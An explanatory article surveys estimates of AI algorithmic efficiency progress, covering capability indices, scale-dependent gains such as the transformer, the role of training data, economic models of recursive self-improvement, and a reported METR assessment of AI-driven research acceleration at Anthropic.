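The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a score between 0 and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The slope is steep when a benchmark's tasks are about equally hard, because a model that can do one can do most of them.

For example, their fit gives GPT-4 a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 a capability of 2.65. On a benchmark with difficulty 0 and slope 1, the formula predicts scores of 83% for GPT-4 and 93% for GPT-5. On a benchmark with difficulty 2 and the same slope, it predicts 40% and 66%. The same difference in capability therefore produces a gap of 10 percentage points on the easier benchmark and 26 on the harder one.

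The data contained 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. That is enough because different models share benchmarks. If one model was scored only on easy benchmarks and another only on hard ones, a third model scored on some of each makes the two comparable. A computer searches for the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best reproduce the known scores. The zero point and the size of a unit are arbitrary, so Ho, Denain and colleagues fixed them by giving one benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

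The capability estimates used no data on when models were released or how much compute they used, yet the frontier rose in a roughly straight line, by 0.55 units a year. A single score per model leaves out some differences in ability. For example, Claude models did better than predicted on a coding benchmark and worse on one that uses images.

The scale is also least reliable at the top. If nearly every model scores close to zero on a benchmark, very different estimates of its difficulty fit the data almost equally well. Ho, Denain and colleagues think they probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks for this reason. The index can compare existing models quite well, but it can't precisely measure the difficulty of a task that no model can yet do.

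To estimate software progress, they related capability to training compute, F:

**C = k × ln(F) + b**

Here k is how much capability rises with compute, and b is the quality of the software. The researchers estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because models within a generation share the same data and methods and differ mainly in scale. The average was 0.168. They used this value to calculate b for other models, and found that b rose by 0.297 a year at the frontier. The compute needed to reach a given capability therefore falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

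Software quality is nearly constant within a generation, so comparing models within one is a sensible answer to Whitfill's objection. But it leaves only twelve models for estimating k. Estimated progress is 4× a year using the Llama 2 models alone and 20× a year using the Llama 3.1 models alone. Across the three generations, the plausible range is from no progress to 50× a year.

Ho, Denain and colleagues also tried other methods on the same data. Estimating k from every model with a known training compute lowered the rate to 2.7×. An ordinary regression on compute and date gave 20×. Fitting lines through models of similar capability gave estimates from 2× to 400×, with a median of about 10×. The central estimates therefore varied more than sevenfold depending on the method.

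### Post-training and benchmark scores

Developers now do much of their work after pretraining, the stage when a model learns to predict text. In post-training, they reward the model for useful answers or for solving problems step by step. Ho and colleagues' 2024 study left out post-training. More recent estimates include some of its benefits, but companies publish very little about how much compute it uses. If a study counts a model's better answers but omits the compute that produced them, it makes software look more efficient than it is.

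The gains are probably large. Epoch AI lists an estimate that early reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, brought an efficiency gain of roughly 10× on some science and mathematics benchmarks. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* describes this as an improvement as big as the transformer, at least on some benchmarks. Anthropic has informally estimated progress in post-training at 3× a year, but did not explain how it reached that figure. Reasoning models also use more compute for each answer, so part of the compute they appear to save in training is instead used when they answer questions.

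Companies may also train models to do well on benchmarks without improving them as much at other work. Ho, Denain and colleagues tested for this by comparing nine recent benchmarks that leading labs report in their announcements with ten that they do not. Models appeared 0.12 units more capable on the reported benchmarks, which is less than three months of progress at the usual rate, and the difference was not statistically significant. This result is good evidence against a very large distortion, although a lab can train for a benchmark without announcing its score. The comparison also covers only benchmarks, and models may improve more slowly at office jobs or research projects than on any of the 19.

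### The range of current estimates

The table shows the main results converted to a common unit. It includes a 2025 estimate by Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker, which Epoch AI lists with the others.

| Estimate | Method | Yearly factor | Range | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2024 | Statistical model, pretraining only | 3× | 1.5–64× (revised) | 7.6 months |
| Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025 | Statistical model | 3× | 2–40× | 7.6 months |
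| Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025 | Capability index and Llama models | 6× | 1–50× | 4.6 months |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025 | Lines at equal capability | 10× | 2–400× | 3.6 months |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025 | Regression on compute and date | 20× | 7–40× | 2.8 months |
| Scher, 2025 | Lines, median slope | 16× | Not given | 3.0 months |
| Scher, 2025 | Lines, weighted average | 60× | Not given | 2.0 months |
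| Mertens and colleagues, 2026 | Regression, shared progress only | About 3.5× | Not given | About 7 months |
| Anson Ho, 2026 | Best guess from all the evidence | 10× | 2–50× (80%) | 3.6 months |

Anson Ho, who led both of the studies cited under his name, gave his best guess at the rate of software progress in Epoch AI's newsletter in February 2026. His estimate covers all training, including post-training, and he joked about how uncertain it was. As a check, he compared GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a later OpenAI model trained with about the same compute. The newer model does much better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and the improvement implies a rate of 2 to 5× a year.

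The estimates that try to isolate shared progress, or progress in pretraining, cluster near 3×. The higher ones mostly include post-training, catching up to existing models, or both. A figure near 10× is reasonable for the falling cost of matching an existing model, but for the frontier, the evidence fits 3× about as well as 10×. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, October 2026) found that sources still disagreed about efficiency progress by an order of magnitude. In its model of AI research, knowing the rate of efficiency progress would settle 45% of the uncertainty about whether AI progress could accelerate without more compute, while knowing every other input would settle only 24%.

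### Software compared with hardware

Whether software is improving faster than hardware depends on what counts as hardware progress. The narrowest measure is how much computing a dollar buys. Epoch AI estimates that this improves by 49% a year for AI chips, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. Growth was nearly flat until mid-2024, then jumped as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. These figures use peak speeds from specification sheets, so gains on real workloads may be larger or smaller.

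Training compute grows 5× a year, much faster than chips improve, because companies have also been buying far more chips and running them for longer. Epoch AI puts the growth in training costs at 3.5× a year. The two figures are consistent, because spending 3.5 times as much on chips that provide 1.4 to 1.5 times as much compute per dollar buys about five times the compute.

| What is growing | Rate | If software improves 3× a year | If software improves 10× a year |
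|---|---|---|---|
| Performance per dollar of AI chips | 1.49× | Software is faster | Software is faster |
| Dollars spent on a frontier training run | 3.5× | Software is slightly slower | Software is faster |
| Operations in a frontier training run | 5× | Software is slower | Software is faster |

At either rate, someone with a fixed budget gains more from better software than from better chips. Only something like Whitfill's ninefold correction, which would cut software progress to 12% a year, would reverse that. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that for very small models, at 10¹⁶ FLOP, software may have improved less than hardware.

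At the frontier, where budgets are also growing, compute has usually contributed more than software. In Hernandez and Brown's figures, software improved 44-fold between 2012 and 2019 while chips improved 11-fold. But the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, while software improved 25-fold. Mertens and colleagues found the same pattern in recent models. The compute behind the top-scoring model rose nearly 5,000-fold over the period they studied, compared with a shared software gain of 7.5-fold, and compute explained 80 to 90% of the best models' performance.

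The growth rate of effective compute is the product of the gains in compute and software. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) conservatively puts it at about 10× a year. Multiplying Epoch AI's figure of 5× a year for training compute by a software rate of 3× gives 15× a year, and a software rate of 10× gives 50×.

Suppose a goal needs a million times today's effective compute. If training compute and software both keep improving at their current rates, AI reaches the goal in 5.1 years at the lower estimate of software progress and 3.5 years at the higher one. If training compute stops growing and all the gains must come from software, it takes 12.6 years at the lower rate and 6 years at the higher one. These longer times assume that software can keep improving at the same rate without larger training runs, which would be wrong if the biggest gains appear only at larger scales.

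## Whether the gains come from new algorithms, better data or larger scale

OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019, and DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 almost six years later. If software improved 10× a year over that time, DeepSeek-V3's methods were about a million times as efficient as GPT-2's. Anson Ho's own best guess is 10× a year, but he calls this result crazy in Epoch AI's newsletter because the two models' algorithms look fairly similar. DeepSeek-V3 has newer versions of several components, but nobody has shown that they save anywhere near that much compute.

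Where the gains came from affects how long they can continue. A steady supply of inventions could keep efficiency rising even if companies stopped training bigger models. If the gains come from a few old inventions that help more as models grow, they would end when the growth did. Gains from better data would last as long as companies could keep finding or making better data.

### Adding up the known inventions

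In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Hans Gundlach, Alex Fogelson and colleagues at MIT tried to account for the 22,000-fold saving that Ho's 2024 estimate implies. They ran ablations, changing one component of a modern model back to an older version and measuring how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same error. Their test model was a transformer with only 3.6 million parameters.

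Each change had a compute-equivalent gain of less than 2. A newer activation function, the formula that sets how strongly each artificial neuron responds, gave 1.17. A better way of representing word order gave 1.44. The largest gain, 1.87, came from moving the step that keeps the network's internal values at a stable size. The choice of schedule for slowing down learning during training made a difference of less than 5%.

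They also compared the modern transformer with an LSTM (long short-term memory network), the leading design for language models before 2017. An LSTM reads a text in order and carries forward a running summary, while a transformer can compare each word directly with all the earlier ones. Multiplying the separate gains predicted that the transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient as the LSTM, but they measured it as 7.9 times as efficient.

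The gains from individual changes probably don't multiply because the parts of a model are suited to one another. Gundlach and colleagues compare an ablation to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might perform worse than it did in the Model T. For four changes to the transformer since 2017, the individual gains multiply to 3.55, but the measured combined gain was 1.33. The size of this gap is uncertain, since comparing individual training runs instead of fitted curves gives a combined gain of 2.7.

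Some inventions are hard to test in such a small model, so the researchers took estimates from other papers: 2× for mixture of experts (described below), 3× for better datasets and about 1.6× for better ways of splitting text into pieces. Multiplying these three estimates and 7.9 together gives about 76, which is still 290 times too small.

### How one invention can look like steady progress

The missing gain could come from scale-dependent improvements, whose compute-equivalent gain changes with the amount of training compute. To look for them, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes. They assumed that no model could get its error below 1.9, because text is partly unpredictable. The error above that floor closely followed a power law in training compute, C:

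**LSTM: error above the floor = 39.7 / C^0.067**

**Early transformer: error above the floor = 74.9 / C^0.089**

The early transformer uses components from around 2017. Its exponent is larger than the LSTM's, so its error falls faster as compute grows. Setting the two errors equal and solving for the LSTM's compute gives a transformer gain of about C^0.328 / 13,000, where C is the transformer's compute.

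| Transformer's compute (FLOP) | Error above the floor | LSTM's compute for the same error | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 2.82 | 1.4 × 10¹⁷ | 14 |
| 10¹⁸ | 1.87 | 6.2 × 10¹⁹ | 62 |
| 10²⁰ | 1.24 | 2.8 × 10²² | 280 |
| 10²² | 0.83 | 1.3 × 10²⁵ | 1,300 |

Every row compares the same two algorithms, the LSTM and the 2017 transformer, so the gain rises from 14 to 1,300 through more compute alone. The paper uses an estimate that the training compute of notable models grew 4.1× a year. At that rate, the transformer's gain over the LSTM grows by 4.1^0.328, or about 1.6×, a year.

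The combined gain from the later refinements, by contrast, changes little with scale, because the modern transformer's exponent (0.093) is close to the early transformer's (0.089).

The researchers identified one other scale-dependent change, in how companies divide compute between a bigger model and more training text. Advice from 2020, known as Kaplan scaling, was to spend most of it on size. With ten times the compute, a company would make its model 5.4 times larger and use 1.9 times as much text. In 2022 the Chinchilla study found that both should grow about equally, by 3.2 times each. By the paper's formula, this correction is worth about 1.2 times the compute at 10²⁰ FLOP and 3.4 times at 10²² FLOP. The estimate assumes that companies followed each recipe in turn, but for many models nobody outside the company knows whether it did.

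### Reconstructing the gains to 2023

For 2023, the paper assumes a training run of 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. At that scale, replacing the LSTM with a Kaplan-style transformer gives a 352× gain, the Chinchilla correction gives 3.7×, and all the scale-independent changes together give 2.6×. The total gain is about 3,360×, or 11.7 doublings, and 88% of those doublings come from the transformer and Chinchilla changes, which depend on scale. The total averages about 2.1× a year from 2012 to 2023.

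The reconstruction and the 22,000 figure still differ by a factor of 6.5. Better data, many small inventions or an error in the exponents could each explain the difference.

The exponents matter greatly because the LSTM runs used less than 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the 2023 figure extrapolates them over five orders of magnitude. Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the LSTM's exponent and the transformer's by 25% in each direction while keeping the measured error at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed. The total gain ranged from 485× to 35,860×. The yearly rate varied less, from 1.8× to 2.6×. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain in every case. The total also differs between versions of the paper. Summaries of the first version give more than 20,000× at 10²³ FLOP, while the abstract for the ICML conference gives 6,930× for the period to 2023.

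A poorly tuned LSTM would make the transformer look better than it is, and researchers have spent years learning how to scale transformers but much less time on LSTMs. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025) shows how much tuning can matter. An optimizer is the rule for adjusting a model's parameters during training. Several new optimizers were said to make training twice as fast, but changing a single setting in the standard recipe gave the old optimizer the same speed-up.

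The result also applies only to the older kind of LSTM. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) compared 292 training runs of a standard transformer with 380 runs of a modernised LSTM and found the modernised LSTM competitive. If researchers had never invented the transformer, they might have found another way to get some of its advantage.

### Growth that depends on the reference algorithm

A series of modern transformers, each trained with more compute than the last, could all use the same mixture-of-experts design. A mixture-of-experts model contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each piece of text, whereas a dense model uses all its parameters every time.

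The compute-equivalent gain of this series grows by about 63% a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays constant at 2 when measured against dense transformers. Both comparisons use the same models and scores, and differ only in the reference algorithm.

The measured exponential growth in software efficiency may therefore just reflect exponential growth in spending on compute. The gain is still real, in that a company using LSTMs would fall further behind each year. But a forecaster who treats 63% a year as the rate of invention, and assumes it will continue after compute stops growing, will overestimate progress.

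Measured software progress also depends on whether we track the frontier or a fixed level of performance. In the worked example, an early transformer needs 10²⁰ FLOP to get within 1.24 of the floor, and it needs the same amount ten years later. Measured at that fixed level, software progress stopped once the transformer arrived, even though the gain over the LSTM kept rising at the frontier. The claim that software progress is exponential is therefore incomplete without a reference algorithm and a compute level.

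The estimate of zero depends on mixture of experts giving the same 2× gain at every scale, but larger experiments contradict that. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained more than 300 models at Ant Group, a Chinese technology company, and found that the gain over dense models grows with compute. They predicted a gain of more than 7× at 10²² FLOP for a model that uses about 3% of its experts at a time. They then trained such a model, and it matched a dense model of 6.1 billion parameters with less than a seventh of the compute. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) uses this result to argue that the 88% share is too low. Growth relative to dense transformers would then be above zero, but much of it would still come from larger training runs.

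### Evidence from larger training runs

No one appears to have repeated the LSTM comparison at a much larger scale. The closest support comes from *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (Chen, Vegesna and colleagues, 2026), which tested a method that starts training with a shallow network and adds layers partway through. They tuned each design separately to keep the comparison fair. The method needed 1.55 times less compute than a standard transformer at 10²⁰ FLOP and 1.8 times less at 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP. The larger run used eight times more compute than any run used to fit their curves, and its error matched the curves' prediction.

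This is good evidence that a change of design can alter the exponent well above the scale of the MIT experiments, but the effect is much weaker than the transformer's. Chen and colleagues project a gain of 2.7 at 10²⁵ FLOP, so each tenfold increase in compute raises the gain by about 11%. The same increase in compute roughly doubles the transformer's gain over the LSTM. The fitted exponents also imply an increase of about 11% for modern transformers over early ones, a difference that Gundlach and colleagues treat as negligible.

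Other gains shrink with scale. In Wen and colleagues' tests, the best new optimizers were 1.4 times as fast as the standard one for models of 0.1 billion parameters but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. Chen and colleagues cite later work in which one of those optimizers keeps a 40% advantage across model sizes when its settings are scaled correctly, so imperfect tuning may explain part of the decline. Either way, a gain measured in a small model is a poor predictor of the gain at the frontier and may overstate or understate it.

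### Better data

The main rival explanation is that models improved because their training text improved. In *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, Beren Millidge (2025) objects that forecasters divide progress into compute and "algorithms", and so count better data as algorithmic progress. His best example is Qwen3, an open model from the Chinese company Alibaba. He describes its design and training setup as practically identical to those of Llama 2, yet it performs vastly better. Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages, while Qwen3 was also trained on huge amounts of synthetic data (text written by other models), including mathematics, code and exam-style questions.

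He also cites the AI labs' spending on data. Scale AI and Surge AI, which supply training data, each had revenue of about $1 billion, and as far as he can tell, most of it came from the big labs. He admits that he has no detailed evidence, and spending is better evidence of what the labs believe than of what the data achieved. To settle the matter, he proposes training models with old and new recipes on old and new data, using the same compute.

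In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) took a public training recipe and a public text collection for each year from 2019 to 2025 and trained models on combinations of them with up to 10¹⁹ FLOP. The oldest pair was GPT-2's recipe with pages linked from Reddit, and the newest was the recipe for OLMo-2, an open model, with a heavily filtered web crawl. They scored the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks because error on a single text collection is a poor way to compare models trained on different ones.

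Newer data gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12× (1.51× a year), and newer recipes gave 3.7× (1.24× a year). Combining the newest data and recipe gave 1.57× a year, or about 15× over six years, well short of the 44× expected if the two gains multiplied. Patel and Han regard the two sources as mostly independent, since adding a data effect to a recipe effect explains 88% of the variation in scores. Measured in compute, though, the gains overlap considerably, much as they did in the MIT ablations.

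The low figure for recipes fits the MIT result, as both comparisons find that refinements to transformers since their introduction reduce the compute needed only a few-fold at small scale. The figure for data is harder to generalise, because it was measured at 10¹⁹ FLOP, 50 million times less than Epoch AI's estimate of Grok 4's training compute, and small models probably gain more from careful data selection. Patel and Han also point out that many recipe changes were meant to keep huge training runs from failing, a benefit that can't be measured in small runs.

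Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026), in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, found that filtering training data can make models worse. They took 670 million tokens (pieces of words) of raw web text, applied five standard filters, and trained models on each version. The unfiltered text gave the worst results at low compute, but the best results for models of 330 million parameters or more after enough passes through the data. Large models also learned something from documents whose words the researchers had shuffled.

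For now, this is more a warning about extrapolation than a description of frontier models. Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on a raw crawl of 240 trillion tokens would overtake training on a filtered version at around 10³⁰ FLOP, about 2,000 times the compute used for Grok 4. Their result also concerns only the removal of text, so it offers little evidence about the value of new text from experts or other models.

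Distillation from a larger model can produce much bigger savings. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. The saving looks this large partly because the 3% excludes the compute used to train the teacher. Distillation can't fully explain the progress, since Ho, Denain and colleagues left distilled models out of their data and still estimated progress at 6× a year. They also assumed that the rate was the same at every scale because they had too little data to test this.

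The 22,000× figure comes from how well models predict standard collections of text. Training on mathematics problems and exam questions may do little to improve those predictions, but it can greatly improve benchmark scores, which most of the higher estimates use. Scale dependence therefore better explains the older trend in prediction error, while training data better explains much of the newer trend in benchmark scores.

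### What the efficiency figures include

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes (2026) argues that well-known estimates of this progress give the same number but measure different things. He sorts the progress into five kinds.

| Kind of progress | Examples | Byrnes's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Core learning algorithm | Network design, optimizers | Probably under 10× since 2018, apart from the transformer and Chinchilla |
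| Longer inputs | Methods that use less memory for long documents | Very important, but he has no figure |
| Tuning for particular hardware | Faster code, lower-precision arithmetic | Perhaps 3× to 20× for a given setup, with a ceiling |
| Data | Expert-written text, synthetic data, distillation | Important, but he has no figure for its effect on training |
| Changes that efficiency does not capture | Reasoning, human feedback, images, tools | Important, and outside the exponential claims |

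His limit for the core algorithm works out at about 30% a year. He attributes most of the eight-month doubling time in Ho's 2024 study to scale dependence.

Byrnes has a different objection to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving about 4× a year. Seven years at that rate would give a 16,000× improvement, which Byrnes finds absurd. He suspects double counting. Suppose a company buys more chips, and coordinating them cuts the usable share of their capacity from 60% to 40%. Its engineers then restore it to 60%. Someone could call that a 1.5× software gain, but the figure for the company's compute growth already includes the new chips in full, so multiplying the two figures would count the same gain twice.

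Byrnes says he has never trained a language model, and Amodei may have meant only that progress had recently reached 4×. Still, anyone who multiplies a company's internal efficiency figure by an outside estimate of compute faces the accounting problem.

Byrnes checks his account against nanochat, a small open model that matches GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests. Training GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and training nanochat costs $73, a fall of about 600× in seven years. Byrnes suggests that cheaper hardware contributed 6×, learning algorithms 5×, hardware tuning 2.5× and better data 8×. He chose these numbers to multiply to 600, so they show only that his account is possible. In his breakdown, algorithms and data together contribute 1.7× a year, close to the 1.57× that Patel and Han measured.

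### Progress without much more training compute

If software progress came only from scale-dependent inventions, it would stop when training compute stopped growing, whereas progress from better data could continue. In February 2026, Anson Ho wrote in Epoch AI's newsletter that capabilities had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute. He thought better data explained this more easily than scale-dependent inventions did, though he believed both had mattered and wasn't sure either was consistent with the numbers.

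Mertens and colleagues found that the compute major developers used to reach a given score fell 50-fold. Larger budgets at the frontier cannot explain this fall, because the later models that reached the same score were smaller, so the methods or the data must have improved. When the researchers repeated their analysis on a hard mathematics benchmark, the shared software gain was 11× instead of 7.5×, and the gap between the most and least efficient models was much wider. They take the wider gap as a sign that some developers had trained specifically for mathematics, which Millidge's account would predict.

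In the same study, Mertens and colleagues calculated that more compute could account for all of the improvement at the frontier, from Llama 2 70B, the best model of their first period, to GPT-4.5, the best of their last. Their data end in March 2025 and so cover little of the period Ho had in mind.

Distillation explains the fall in compute needed to reach a fixed score better than it explains progress at the frontier, although a leading company can let its own model think for a long time and then train it to reach the same answers faster. The small improvements to the core algorithm that Byrnes discusses would also continue without more compute, but at 30% a year they are too slow to explain what Ho describes.

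Post-training is the biggest gap in this evidence. The MIT study covers inventions only up to 2023, and neither it nor Patel and Han's experiment tests reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for correct answers. Forethought thinks the use of reinforcement learning in reasoning models probably produced the largest single leap of recent years. This method may depend on scale, because a model has to get some answers right before it can be rewarded, and small models stop improving sooner. No one has measured how the gain from this method changes with compute. Data and post-training are also hard to separate, because developers pay for the problems, solutions and simulated websites that this training uses.

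The source of the gains changes forecasts considerably. If training compute stops growing, a goal that needs a million times today's effective compute is 12.6 years away at a software rate of 3× a year, but about 31 years away at the 1.57× that Patel and Han measured. The lower rate leaves out post-training, so it is probably too low, but 3× may include gains that would disappear without larger training runs. Forethought adds that 3× could instead be too low, because larger models may have made possible some inventions that nobody has found yet. Past progress at small scales would then be a poor guide to what researchers could still find at today's scale.

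Most of the text collections in Patel and Han's experiment are selections from the same web crawl, and selecting more carefully can bring only limited gains. Companies can pay for new material, but Millidge thinks the need for so much of it shows that models still lack the kind of learning general AI would require. He doubts that experts could write examples for every human skill. If he is right, rapid gains on benchmarks are little evidence of how well models will do on tasks for which nobody has yet built training data.

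## What sustains the rate of progress in AI research

AI companies have been spending far more each year on training data, experiments and researchers. The cost of the largest training runs alone has grown 3.5× a year. If steady progress depends on inputs that grow this quickly, it will last only as long as they keep growing.

Moore's law is the standard example of steady progress that takes increasing effort to sustain. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues measured the research behind it, and Human Shaped Problems' *the meter* summarises their finding that keeping the doublings on schedule now takes about eighteen times as much research as it once did. Transistor counts alone don't show this increase, because they kept doubling at the same rate.

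### The standard model

Economists describe this with an equation for how quickly ideas accumulate. Let A be software efficiency, meaning how much a company gets from a given amount of compute. Let R be research effort, which combines people's work with the compute used for experiments. Then:

**growth rate of A = c × R^λ × A^(−β)**

The constant c sets the units. The exponent λ (lambda) describes how strongly the growth rate responds to extra effort. Doubling the effort doubles the growth rate if λ is 1, but raises it by only 41% if λ is 0.5, perhaps because teams duplicate each other's work. The exponent β (beta) describes how much harder new ideas are to find as software improves. If β is 1, the same effort produces half the growth rate once efficiency has doubled.

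Efficiency grows at a steady rate only if these two effects cancel out, so that R^λ rises in proportion to A^β. A is then proportional to R^r, where r = λ/β is the returns to software research. If r is 2, each doubling of cumulative research effort quadruples efficiency. Over a long period of steady growth, the logarithmic growth rate of efficiency is r times that of effort.

Suppose efficiency has been tripling every year because research effort has too, with λ and β both equal to 1. If effort then stays at its current level, efficiency rises 2.1-fold in the first year, 1.5-fold in the second and 1.3-fold in the third. After five years it has risen 6.5-fold, compared with 243-fold if effort had kept tripling. Progress slows even though effort has not fallen, because the same effort raises efficiency by a smaller proportion each year.

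If effort keeps growing, but at half its former logarithmic rate, software progress eventually settles at half its former rate too.

### When AI does the research

More efficient software lets the same chips run more AI researchers, or better ones. If AI did all the research, R would therefore grow along with A. In the simplest case R is proportional to A, and the equation becomes:

**growth rate of A = c × A^(λ−β)**

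If r is greater than 1, λ is greater than β, and growth speeds up as software improves. If r is less than 1, growth gradually fades. If r is exactly 1, growth continues at a constant rate without any increase in human effort. The table shows what happens when the first doubling takes six months and λ is 0.6.

| Returns to research (r) | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Tenth doubling | First ten doublings together |
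|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.93 | 3.2 months | 45 months |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 6 months | 60 months |
| 0.8 | 1.11 | 15 months | 100 months |

When r is 1.2, the doublings in efficiency shorten so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into about seven and a half years. Efficiency can't double infinitely many times, so something outside the equation would have to stop the process first. Even when r is 0.8, efficiency rises about a thousandfold in a little over eight years.

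The table assumes that AI supplies all the research effort and that doubling A doubles R. Today people still do much of the work, and experiments need chips, which better software doesn't provide. If doubling A instead multiplies R by 2^s, where s is close to 0 when AI barely helps, growth accelerates without outside help only if r × s is greater than 1. AI improving the AI that succeeds it is usually called recursive self-improvement (RSI). *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* makes the same point for more complicated models, in which acceleration depends on the product of the responses around each feedback loop.

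A loop with a strength (r × s) below 1 still speeds up research. AI's help improves the software, the better software gives more help, and so on, with each round adding less than the one before. If people and chips keep growing at their old rate, the growth rate of efficiency eventually rises by a factor of:

**1 / (1 − loop strength)**

A strength s of 0.2 makes progress 1.25 times as fast, 0.5 makes it twice as fast, and 0.67 makes it three times as fast. AI can therefore double the speed of research without setting off a runaway process. Extrapolating is risky because s rises as AI takes over more of the work.

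### Why estimates of r fall on both sides of 1

The simplest way to estimate r is to divide the logarithmic growth rate of software efficiency by that of research inputs. Both rates are uncertain. Plausible estimates of efficiency growth range from Patel and Han's 1.57× a year to Anson Ho's 10×. For inputs, one could use the 3.5× growth in training costs as a proxy for research spending, or count only researchers. If the number of researchers had grown a hundredfold in a decade, that would be about 1.6× a year.

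| Software progress per year | r if inputs grow 3.5× a year | r if inputs grow 1.6× a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.57× | 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 3× | 0.9 | 2.3 |
| 10× | 1.8 | 4.9 |

These rough calculations show why the disagreement persists. At 3× a year, r is below 1 if the input that matters is spending and well above 1 if it is people. This also explains why Tadepalli found that the rate of efficiency progress accounted for so much of the uncertainty about acceleration. If some of the measured progress came from larger training runs making old inventions more valuable, research produced less of it and all these values of r are too high.

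The phrase "ideas are getting harder to find" can mislead, as the same calculation shows for chips. An eighteenfold increase in research is 4.2 doublings, and transistor counts doubled almost 22 times between 1971 and 2015. If the two figures cover roughly the same period, r for chips was about 5, even though each doubling took more work than the last. Progress in chips did not run away, because s was small. Faster computers helped engineers design chips, but the engineers still did most of the work.

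Published assessments of today's loop mostly put its strength below 1. The futurist Ramez Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, calculates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. That implies a strength of 0.1 to 0.2 and a speed-up of at most 1.25 times. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also finds, in a back-of-the-envelope calculation, that the loops are too weak to sustain an acceleration, though they appear to be strengthening.

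Predictions for fully automated research are much higher. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* cites a study based on interviews with AI researchers that put the possible speed-up at 2 to 20 times. It also reports a scenario from Tom Davidson of Forethought in which capabilities increase a thousandfold in a year. These forecasts conflict less with Naam's figure than they appear to, because they assume a much larger s. The remaining disagreement is about r and whether s can get close to 1 while research still depends on chips.

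### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The most direct evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November. METR staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The blogger thezvi quotes much of the report in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, including a list of the evidence METR saw: scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, headcount, staff surveys, spending on AI agents and about 15 interviews.

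METR measured progress with Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's capability index. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR also considered the other evidence and judged overall that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3.

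Unreleased models affected the result. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that Anthropic finished training three of them between July and October. An earlier estimate, published with the Haiku 5.5 model, put the acceleration at 1.7 times, and Infobae attributes the difference between that estimate and the later result to the newer models. With only public models, thezvi concedes, one could argue that there was a single jump when Anthropic released Claude Mythos and that the rate of progress otherwise stayed the same.

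METR was confident that training compute had not begun to grow faster. Its best guess was that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. According to Rodriguez in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, METR reasoned that a hiring spree, a large amount of new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it had lasted so long.

In the central estimate, progress accelerated from 1 to 1.9. 80% of that increase is 0.72, so AI's help alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast. In the simple model, that corresponds to a loop strength of about 0.4, which is twice the top of Naam's range but well below 1. Growth may not have settled yet, in which case the loop could be stronger.

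Evidence from inside the company supports the same conclusion but is hard to quantify. In informal polls, staff using the best internal model reported being about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, since people gave them with little thought and speeding up individuals does not speed up a whole company by the same amount. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports eight times as much code per engineer per day in the second quarter of 2026, but says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, infers from the same figure that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' output. He assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues disagree.

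The public can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic, which had the right to remove confidential information, redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish's explanation that the details were commercially sensitive and might have shown others how to go faster. McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions but said it was hard to tell exactly how much AI was speeding up research. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes that METR takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models. The article also mentions disagreements within METR's team.

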